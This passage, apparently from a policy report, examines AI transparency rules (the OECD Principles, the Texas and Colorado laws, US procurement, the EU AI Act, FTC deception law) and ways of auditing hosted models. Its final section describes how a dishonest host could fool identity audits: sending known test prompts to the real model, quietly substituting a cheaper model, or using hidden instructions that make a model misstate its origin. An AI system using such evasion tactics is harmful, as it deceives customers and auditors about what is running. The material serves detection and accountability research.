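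Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that new indicators cannot explain. Stricter standards are also unlikely to fully explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, since Google lost only 6 and Amazon 2 under the same standards. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved their scores significantly.

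### What developers leave out

Developers disclose least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models after release, and the economic effects of that use. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model.

The missing data on use is a particular problem for the benefits vendor. If other customers have tried the model on handwritten medical letters and given up, the vendor would want to know before trying it too. The developer may not have this information, but the vendor cannot tell whether the developer lacks it or is withholding it.

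Most developers publish test results, which an agency might consider more useful than facts about computing power. But they often give too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. If a model's training data included the questions in a reading test, a score of 96 percent is weak evidence of how well it will read an applicant's letter.

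Companies that focus on business customers scored much better than the rest. The OECD's finding that such companies disclose information mainly through contracts comes from a different sample. Its first 20 respondents included telecoms operators and consultancies, whereas the index covers four business-focused model developers: IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon. A company can also disclose information both in contracts and publicly. If IBM has prepared an answer about training data for a bank, for example, it can publish that answer with little extra work.

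A developer can let people download a model while disclosing little about how it was made. Developers that offer downloads scored higher for transparency on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were all in the bottom half. An agency could run one of their models on its own computers and still know little about the data used to train it.

### Does one set of questions suit every company?

The OECD Principles call for information that is "appropriate to the context", but the index applies the same 100 indicators to Midjourney as to IBM. It measures whether information is public, not whether the people who need it receive it or can use it. A developer that gives every business customer a frank, confidential list of its model's faults earns no points for doing so, although the list may be what the benefits agency needs. Another developer earns a point for disclosing its energy consumption,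 which won't help an official check a recommendation.

A developer's score therefore does not prove whether it meets Principle 1.3. The same caution applies to the Hiroshima reports. For example, IBM has not filed one, but this does not show that it is secretive.

Even so, uniform questions are more reasonable for foundation models than for most AI systems. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every context it will be used in, so the developer has to publish information that is useful in many of them. The vendor and the agency can then select the information that matters for benefits.

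Differences in context also explain the scores poorly. Amazon and IBM both focus on business customers, but Amazon belongs to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. If companies were simply fitting disclosure to their customers' needs, the two scores should be much closer. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much the company prioritizes it. They also suggest that the largest US developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

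Another option is to design the questions for one sector. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 language models for use in German public administration. The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned technology company. They test the models on tasks such as summarising documents in German, and use a matrix of questions to assess how transparent each provider is. Transparency is one of several governance criteria, alongside energy consumption, the tendency to invent facts and alignment with German constitutional values. No model was best on every criterion, so an agency would have to decide how much transparency matters to it compared with, say, better summaries.

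A benchmark for one sector can fit its context fairly closely, as can a fixed list for benefit refusals. Dalerci and colleagues observe that German public bodies often choose models based on media coverage or a preference for providers from a particular country. A rough comparison of what each provider discloses would be a better basis for choosing, but it would not show whether an agency passes any of the information on to applicants.

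### The case for and against a common minimum

The best argument for a minimum level of disclosure is that voluntary disclosure varies far more than the differences between companies can justify. Buyers need comparable answers, and so do companies that want credit for good practice. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company has less reason to take part in the Hiroshima framework if outsiders cannot tell that its practices are better than its competitors'. For the 2024 edition of the index, many companies released information within months of being asked, which weakens the claim that companies disclose little because they have to. Neither cost nor secrecy can have been the main obstacle in those cases.

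Participants in the Hiroshima framework strongly oppose any ranking of their reports because they say it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This fear is reasonable, since a vendor that admits its product misreads one letter in five looks worse than one that never measured its errors. But their objection is to scoring results, which a minimum disclosure requirement need not do. A developer gets credit in the index for disclosing an error rate, whether the rate is good or bad.

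Small companies have a better objection: a firm that builds a narrow product on someone else's model often can't answer questions about training data because the developer hasn't shared that information. Bogen and colleagues warn that requests for too much detail may put off smaller firms in particular. A fixed list also goes out of date quickly, and the index needed a new one after two editions.

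Anthropic makes a related argument in its post, complaining of a "patchwork of overlapping expectations" in which the G7 code and the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul call for similar information at different levels of detail. It wants a standard reporting structure that is flexible enough to accommodate new testing methods. Anthropic has an interest in less paperwork, and its Hiroshima report is hard to compare with other companies' reports because it consists largely of references to its Transparency Hub. But Anthropic is right about the duplication, and a six-person vendor would gain more from a single format than Anthropic would.

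These are good reasons to keep a minimum short, vary it by role and revise it regularly, but not to do without one. The OECD already requires participants to answer every question, but it sets almost no minimum for what the answers must contain. Bogen and colleagues recommend that it identify some minimum expectations for the answers, with accessible summaries for general readers and technical annexes for experts.

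A sensible minimum for a model developer to disclose would be the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its known faults, how the developer tested it, the version and date the information applies to, and a contact for questions. The developer could mark any item "not measured" or "withheld", as long as it gave a reason. This would protect trade secrets and still let the vendor see what was missing.

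Companies could meet a common minimum and still give false answers, so Bogen and colleagues also want them to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it, when, and what they found. Without this, the agency could compare two error rates but would not know whether to trust either one.

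## Laws and government contracts that make disclosure binding

A company that gives false answers in its Hiroshima report may lose its place on the OECD's list, which is a mild penalty. Governments can attach heavier consequences to the same kind of document in four main ways. A law can protect companies that follow a framework, a government buyer can require certain documents before buying, a statute can set its own list of disclosures, and a consumer protection agency can treat a false public claim as deception. Statutory lists help refused applicants most, because the other methods mainly produce information for buyers and officials.

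### A legal defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits several harmful uses of AI and refers to NIST in one of its defences. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to its codified text. Companies may not, for example, develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to encourage self-harm or crime. A discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent.

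A company that has broken the Act escapes liability if it discovers the violation through:

- feedback, for instance from a customer
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, provided the company "substantially complies" with a recognised framework.

The framework can be the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the main NIST framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It can also be another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk, presumably including the main NIST framework.

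Following NIST is therefore not a general defence. A company that found the problem through testing or feedback does not have to follow the framework to use the defence, so following it helps only a company that found the problem in some other way, such as by going through its own files.

Suppose the benefits vendor sells its product in Texas, and a quarterly review reveals that an employee deliberately made the product stricter with applicants born abroad. If the state attorney general sues, the vendor will need evidence both that its review uncovered the violation and that it was substantially complying with the profile. The Act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST sets no pass mark, so the two sides could easily disagree about it. A sensible file would contain:

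- the review procedure and the dated report of the discovery
- a list of the actions in the profile that the vendor had adopted, with records of the work
- its reasons for leaving out the others
- the version of the profile it was using.

A policy that the vendor wrote after hearing from the attorney general would be poor evidence.

Read literally, the defence requires a company to discover a violation but not to correct it. Relying on that reading would be risky, since a judge may be reluctant to excuse a company that found intentional discrimination and did not stop it. Using the Act's separate cure period is safer. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies as needed. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to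 $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

The Act also lists information the attorney general can request after a consumer complains through the office's website. The list includes the system's purpose, the type of training data, the inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring after deployment. This is similar to the content of a system card, but it goes to an investigator and only after a complaint.

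Consumers get much less information. A Texas government agency must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, before or at the time of the interaction, even when this is obvious. The notice must be in plain language, and the agency may provide it through a link. The requirement would cover a chatbot on the benefits agency's website, but probably not the tool that recommended refusal, because the official, not the applicant, interacted with it. NIST's definition of transparency also leaves out people in the applicant's position.

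### How Colorado replaced its defence with a list

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, contained a stricter version of the Texas defence. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation. It also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with another framework that met the Act's conditions. The company had to prove that it met these requirements.

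No company ever used this defence, because the Act never took effect. The state postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in federal court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation.

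The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence for companies that follow a framework, and it drops the old requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Instead, it specifies what information companies must pass on when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a public benefit. In the benefits case, the vendor would be the developer and the agency would be the deployer.

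| When | Who informs whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| When the deployer uses the tool | Developer to deployer | Intended uses and known harmful uses, categories of training data if known, known limitations, instructions for use and human review, and what the deployer needs for its own notices |
| Within a reasonable time of an important change | Developer to deployer | Notice of updates and of changes to the tool's uses or limitations |
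| Before the tool influences a decision | Deployer to consumer | Notice that it uses such a tool, and how to get more information |
| Within 30 days of an adverse decision | Deployer to consumer | A plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it, how to ask about the tool and the data, and the consumer's rights |
| On request after an adverse decision | Deployer to consumer | Instructions for obtaining and correcting personal data, and a human review where "commercially reasonable" |

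These lists remove much of the discretion that Principle 1.3 leaves to the agency. The poor refusal letter, which mentioned "digital tools, including artificial intelligence", would fail because it does not describe what the tool did. The good letter goes further than the statute because it identifies the disputed $700 and the bank statement it came from, whereas under the statute the applicant may have to ask for the sources of the data.

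The law's definition of human review requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the available primary evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also know the output's main limitations and the main factors behind it. An official who only confirms what score the tool gave would not meet this standard.

There are several gaps:

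- **Summaries.** The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model leaves a medical letter out of the case file, the applicant may have no right to know, although the OECD's 2024 text covers "content" that affects people.
- **Scores.** An applicant can ask the agency to correct the $700 but not the score of 82, because the right of correction does not extend to scores, predictions and opinions.
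- **Public agencies.** The law expressly covers decisions on public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado". This leaves some doubt about whether a state agency counts.
- **Trade secrets.** A deployer may withhold them if it tells the consumer that it is doing so. Under the repealed Act it also had to give a basis for withholding them.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. The office filed a first draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft covers what notices must contain after an adverse decision, so the final rules may require more than the statute does.

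The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least 12 more months after the final rules appear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that companies cannot plan around the attorney general's stated intention to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", because it does not bind future enforcement. That point is fair, but it is a weaker argument for delaying everything, because the basic lists have been in the statute since May, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to cure a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who receives no notice can complain but cannot sue under it.

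### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, in which he criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (GovWin IQ, *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*). Federal agencies have also sought to intervene in lawsuits against state AI laws, according to White & Case's *AI Watch* tracker. In July 2026, Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed them.

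An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Texas and Colorado laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. But federal pressure can weaken enforcement. In a signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's final text, the governor promised that if federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules, Texas agencies will act to protect their federal funding. A vendor should comply with the state laws for now and avoid making its product's documentation depend on a single state's list.

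### What the US government asks for when it buys a language model

Government buyers can obtain information through contracts without a new statute. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told federal agencies what to request when they buy large language models. The memorandum implements an executive order requiring models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It binds agencies, while vendors' obligations come from their contracts.

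Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

1. an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
2. a model card, system card or data card, or a combination of these
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, such as an email inbox.

If the planned use calls for it, an agency may also request fuller information:

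| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions given to the model, types of output it filters, training outside the US, changes made to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government, including US states |
| Tests | Results and methods of bias tests, scores for accuracy and honesty |
| Customer controls | Tools for adding instructions or comparing models, features that cite sources |
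| Changes by other companies | Filters, instructions or further training that a reseller has added |

Vought advises agencies to avoid, "where practicable", forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A benefits agency loses little by following this advice, since no official could work out from billions of numbers why the product treats loans as wages. The product's standing instructions might reveal the reason immediately, if they include a line such as "Treat unexplained deposits as income". Vendors may consider those instructions confidential too, but the memorandum expressly lists them among the things an agency can request.

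The requirements also cover language models inside other products. A federal agency buying the benefits software would have to ask about the underlying model, and the vendor would have to get the answers from the model developer. Vought accepts that companies further from the developer usually have less information. If the developer will not share it, the agency has to decide whether it knows enough to buy the software.

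The list's main weakness is that requests for fuller information should focus on truthfulness and neutrality, while a benefits agency has more pressing questions, such as how often the product misreads a bank statement. The agency could argue that such errors are a matter of truthfulness, but asking for error rates on separate grounds in the same tender would be simpler. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare offers if the tender includes relevant criteria.

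Agencies should state in the contract that disclosure requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier to terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, such as a false or missing document. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors that knowingly submit false claims for government money. A vendor that knowingly supplied a false system card to win a contract could therefore face penalties under the Act as well as lose the contract.

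Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Both criticisms seem justified. The memorandum doesn't require an independent check of the bias tests that vendors give agencies. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they must do so before exercising an option to extend them. An agency that wants better evidence can run the product on its own past cases before buying it.

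The memorandum is in force, but Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* notes that it will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not apply to state agencies, but they could copy the list into their own contracts. The memorandum does not require agencies to pass the documents on to applicants.

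### The EU AI Act's named recipients and contents

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to turning the OECD's general wording into specific duties. Article 13 covers what suppliers of high-risk systems, which the Act calls "providers", must tell the organisations that use them. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 50 covers notices to people who encounter AI, and Article 53 covers general-purpose models.

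| Article | Who receives information? | What do they receive? | Where does discretion remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions covering the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and maintenance | The "appropriate type and degree of transparency"; results for particular groups and details of the data only "when appropriate" |
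| 50 | People who interact directly with AI, or who see certain AI-generated content | Notice that they are dealing with AI or that the content is artificial | No notice of interaction if AI is obvious; artistic works need disclosure only in an "appropriate manner" |
| 53 | Regulators on request, companies that build on the model, and the public | Technical documentation for regulators, capabilities and limitations for companies, and a summary of the training content for the public | Technical documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" |

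The word "appropriate" appears in all three, but it has a different function than in Principle 1.3. Under Article 13, the degree of transparency is appropriate if it enables the provider and the organisation using the system to meet their duties under the Act. An agency must be able to interpret the output and use it properly, so a vendor cannot defend a vague manual by saying it considered the manual appropriate. Regulators can disagree and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

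For the benefits product, Article 13 would give the agency much of what it needs. The instructions must state how accurate the product is and which measure of accuracy the vendor used. They must also describe known circumstances that may put people's rights at risk, which should include a tendency to mistake loans for wages. They have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a vendor could argue against including error rates for older applicants. But a vendor that knows its product misreads twice as many of their documents would struggle to justify leaving this out.

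Article 53 requires the model developer to give the vendor enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, while protecting trade secrets. This information must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and number of parameters, and information on the training data. Developers that lost points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for not publishing such information may still withhold much of it from the public, but not from companies that build on their models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

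The applicant receives none of this. Article 50 also does little for the applicant, who never interacted with the tool. But Article 26 requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or assists a decision about them. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

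The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 26, which were due to apply from August 2026. White & Case note that it amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, after a political agreement in May. The European Commission's original proposal, published in November 2025, set 2 December 2027 as the latest date for the rules to start applying to systems like the benefits tool. The proposal did not change the lists in Articles 13 and 53.

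Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI has applied since August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market have extra time to mark their output. A European agency signing a three-year contract today should ask for the information that Article 13 requires, because that article is likely to take effect before the contract ends.

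### When a public claim becomes deception

A company that owes nobody a disclosure still has to be truthful about what it claims to do. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices in the US. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if:

- it is likely to mislead customers
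- those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim.

Voluntary commitments can meet this test. Under Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the US, American companies could choose whether to commit to a set of privacy rules. The FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

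A claim to follow NIST's framework is harder to disprove, because NIST keeps no register of companies and lets them choose their subcategories. Suppose the benefits vendor has adopted only three policies and writes on its website, "We follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." The claim may be literally true, but a reasonable buyer could take it to mean that the vendor tests its product and handles complaints. A statement such as "We test every release for errors on handwritten letters" is much easier to check, and the vendor would have a serious problem if it had no test records for its last two releases.

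Relying on deception law for transparency gives companies a reason to be vague, whereas the OECD and NIST ask for specific information. Buyers can ask what a company means by "follow" and write the answer into the contract. Breaking that promise is then a breach, whether or not it misled anyone. Deception law can also apply to model cards and Hiroshima reports if a company uses them to win customers.

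Deception law does not fit the refused applicant's situation well. The applicant did not choose the software and probably never saw the vendor's website, so it is hard to argue that the claim affected any of their decisions. The agency relied on the claim, but it is a public body with its own remedies under the contract.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC was looking into possible consumer protection violations by AI companies and had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported the same month that the FTC was using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

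A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The reported subjects of the inquiries also do not include claims to follow the NIST framework or the OECD Principles. The inquiries therefore show that statements about safeguards can attract the FTC's attention, but not that the agency will treat a framework claim as a binding promise. Enforcement also depends heavily on the agency's priorities. White & Case report that federal agencies have set aside some earlier settlements as part of a deregulatory agenda.

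### How governments apply the same principle differently

Countries that adhere to the OECD Principles can choose how to implement them, and other governments have written rules on the same subjects. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024), a comparison for Digital Policy Alert, sorts national requirements into three categories: marking AI-generated content, actively disclosing information, and answering requests for it. It divides disclosure into telling people that a system is in use and providing technical details.

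The comparison is more useful as a guide to the options than as a list of current law. It includes rules of different legal status. Its American examples are the NIST framework, a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights and an executive order by President Biden. The first two were never binding, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The categories still work well for newer laws, and the table applies them to rules that affect people directly.

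| Rule | Who learns something? | When? | What? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, government AI systems | Consumers who interact with the system | Before or during the interaction | That it is AI |
| Colorado, important decisions | Everyone facing such a decision, with more for those who lose out | Before the tool's use, within 30 days of an adverse decision, and on request | The tool's role, the data and the person's rights |
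| EU, Article 50 | People who interact directly with AI | By the first interaction | That it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU, Article 86 | People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions | On request after the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| China, recommendation algorithms | Users of the service | While the service is available | That an algorithm makes recommendations, and its basic principles and purpose |

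Laws differ even on the simplest disclosure, telling people that they are dealing with AI. Texas requires government agencies to give notice even when the use of AI is obvious, while the EU makes an exception for obvious cases, as did Colorado's repealed Act. The EU's exception avoids pointless notices, but companies have to judge what is obvious to someone else. This is becoming harder as chatbots sound more human, so the Texas rule is probably better for public services, where a short notice adds almost no burden.

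The rules differ more on explanations. Colorado requires the deployer to send a description after an adverse decision, while Article 86 requires people to ask for one. An automatic notice helps applicants who do not know their rights, probably most of them. Explanations given on request can be more detailed because the agency has to prepare fewer of them. Colorado combines the two by requiring a basic notice and letting people ask for the rest.

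Some of this variation is reasonable. China's rules on recommendation algorithms cover services such as video feeds, where most individual recommendations have small consequences and few users want a notice about each one. A general description suits those users better than it would suit someone who has lost a benefit. The different treatment of applicants in Texas and Colorado is harder to justify by context, since both may have lost the same benefit because of the same misread bank statement.

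White & Case observes that international principles are meant to encourage consistency but do not seem to have achieved it. Vendors can manage the differences because most of the lists cover similar facts. A single file on the product's purpose, known faults, training data, test results and version history would cover much of what Texas investigators, Colorado deployers, federal buyers and European agencies may request. The applicant has no similar way around the differences, and gets more information than the local law requires only if the agency chooses to send it.

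## Models used over the internet and what their customers are told

A vendor's file on its product goes out of date when the underlying model changes, and a vendor that rents the model over the internet may not notice it. The benefits vendor sends each document to an endpoint, an internet address where a host takes requests for a named model, and gets text back. The provider of a hosted model can alter the model, its safety policies or the computers it runs on without changing the address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a company receives a numbered new version and tests it before deciding whether to adopt it.

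### What hosting hides

The table gives a hypothetical example of each thing that a customer of a hosted AI service may be unable to see.

| Hidden from the customer | Possible effect in the benefits case |
|---|---|
| The model itself | The host runs a cheaper, compressed copy that misreads more figures |
| The version | An update changes how the model treats bank deposits, but the vendor's log shows the same name as before |
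| Filters | A safety filter blocks a medical letter that mentions self-harm, so the case summary omits it |
| Hidden instructions | The provider tells the model to keep its answers short, and the summary loses a detail that mattered |
| Routing between models | Letters that look simple go to a smaller model |
| Data retention | The provider keeps copies of medical letters for longer than the agency has told applicants |

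On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Many methods for verifying a model need deeper access than customers have when they use it over the internet, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). These customers usually see only a fixed interface and have to check the answers afterwards, without the provider's internal logs. Testing the answers can still reveal a good deal about the model, but it can't show how long the provider keeps a letter the customer submits. For that, the customer depends on the contract or an audit.

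### What NIST asks about outside suppliers

Neither NIST nor the OECD has a separate rule for hosted AI services, so customers have to apply general passages about suppliers. In the NIST framework, those passages are GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3, which cover software, data and models from other organisations. The table combines the subcategories with suggestions from the Playbook. The last column is an inference, because NIST addresses its guidance to the organisation that relies on the supplier.

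| Subcategory | What the customer does | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Sets policies on testing outside systems and on understanding how they work | Information on training data, methods, assumptions and limits, and complete instructions |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Plans for the failure of high-risk outside systems, including backups | Prompt word of a failure |
| MAP 4.1 | Reviews contracts, test results, release schedules and plans for managing changes | Those documents |
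| MAP 4.2 | Identifies and documents its internal controls on outside components | Answers to the customer's questions about risk |
| MANAGE 3.1 | Monitors outside systems and stops using those that exceed its tolerance for risk | Notice of changes and known faults |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitors the ready-made models that its own product is built on | The name and version of each model |

The benefits vendor is also a customer, so it should do this work for the model it rents. The agency should do the same for the vendor's product, and it can reasonably ask to see the vendor's results instead of repeating its work.

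Two of the Playbook's suggestions are especially useful for hosted services. NIST advises organisations under MAP 4.2 to treat a supplier that prevents or hampers the mapping of risks as a sign of increased risk. A vendor that asks which version it uses and gets no answer should therefore record this as such a sign. NIST also lists an inconsistent release schedule, sparse documentation and incomplete management of software changes as warning signs under MANAGE 3.1. A customer can check all three without access to the model.

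NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 treats the value chain as a risk in its own right, since components from other companies can make a system harder to understand and its faults harder to trace. Its suggestions for customers include:

- contract clauses that let them evaluate a supplier's processes
- continuous monitoring of suppliers' systems
- a fallback, which may be processing by hand
- a request for notification of serious incidents.

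On incident disclosure, the Profile encourages organisations to log incidents and keep version histories, much as the Playbook does under MANAGE 4.3. With a hosted service, this work falls on both the provider and the customer agency, because the provider has the version history while the agency receives the complaints.

A customer can follow every suggestion and still get nothing from a provider that has not agreed to supply it.

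### Early evidence from GPT-4

The best-known early evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same concerns OpenAI's models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. On one task, deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

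When asked whether a number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 usually worked through the problem step by step, as the researchers had requested. The June version skipped the steps and classified almost every number as not prime, which was correct about half the time because half of the numbers were not prime.

Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code in June than in March, which may matter more to a benefits vendor. Software built to read "1,100" can easily fail when it receives "The applicant's income is 1,100."

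Much newer models have since replaced both. The study compared two dated versions that were available side by side, so it does not show that OpenAI changed a dated version without telling anyone. It is good evidence that an update can make a model better at one task and worse at another.

### Do hosts serve the model they name?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so other companies can host the models and researchers can compare a host's copy with the original. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) made this comparison for four of Meta's Llama models, testing 31 endpoints at nine hosts in summer 2024.

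A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one odd answer proves little. The researchers therefore collected an average of ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts, from both the host and Meta's published weights. They tested whether the host's answers differed from those from the weights by more than chance would explain. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed this test. An audit cost less than a dollar.

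At the time, only Fireworks AI and Together AI disclosed techniques that could change the answers. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that no host learned of the research before publication.

A host that fails the test may have compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, or may have implemented a setting incorrectly. Failure therefore does not prove that the host cheated, or even that its answers were worse. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the difference in two endpoints' answers and the difference in their accuracy. But some of the differences in answers were large. Those from Perplexity's copy of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5's did.

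Either way, the developer's model card describes the original model, so the error rates it gives the customer may not apply to the copy that processes the applicant's letters.

### Catching a host that cheats

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest host could try to pass such a test. It could recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model, or it could use a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. The researchers also trained software to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but it did no better than chance. Models gave reliable answers to questions about their own size or compression less than 5 percent of the time, and a hidden instruction could make a model name the wrong developer.

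Cai and colleagues see more promise in two other approaches. The first uses the probability that the model gave to each word, which some providers return and which is harder to fake than text. The second is secure hardware, which could prove which model is running. Both can help an honest provider reassure customers, but they depend on the provider's co-operation, which a dishonest one will probably refuse.

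Methods that use only text have improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case where a host answers one request in ten with a substitute model. This is hard to detect because honest hosts also change the answers when they choose different settings and add instructions without documenting them. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. The method adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the odd answers that remain.

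With 200 requests, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits at any of 26 ordinary endpoints. It detected model substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings, but never in the worst setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Auditors need a copy of the genuine model, so the method cannot check closed models such as Claude or GPT. If honest hosts documented their settings, dishonest hosts would find it harder to blame the effects of a substitution on theirs.

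The worst results come from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models or sell it in countries where the developer does not. A public agency should avoid them altogether. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

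These figures don't cover developers' own services or authorised cloud hosts. But even reputable work can rely on resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. An agency should therefore ask its vendor which companies its requests pass through to reach the model.

### How often do models change without notice?

A customer that cannot compare a closed model with the original can still compare the model's outputs over time. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate around a stable average, so a sudden, lasting shift suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed.

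The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one for every 14 months of monitoring an endpoint. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They saw no change at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

When researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Customers might get a fuller answer than researchers, but they would have to know when to ask.

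Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts, returned these probabilities, which is an important limitation of the method. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the text that a model returns. They look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which word is more likely. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

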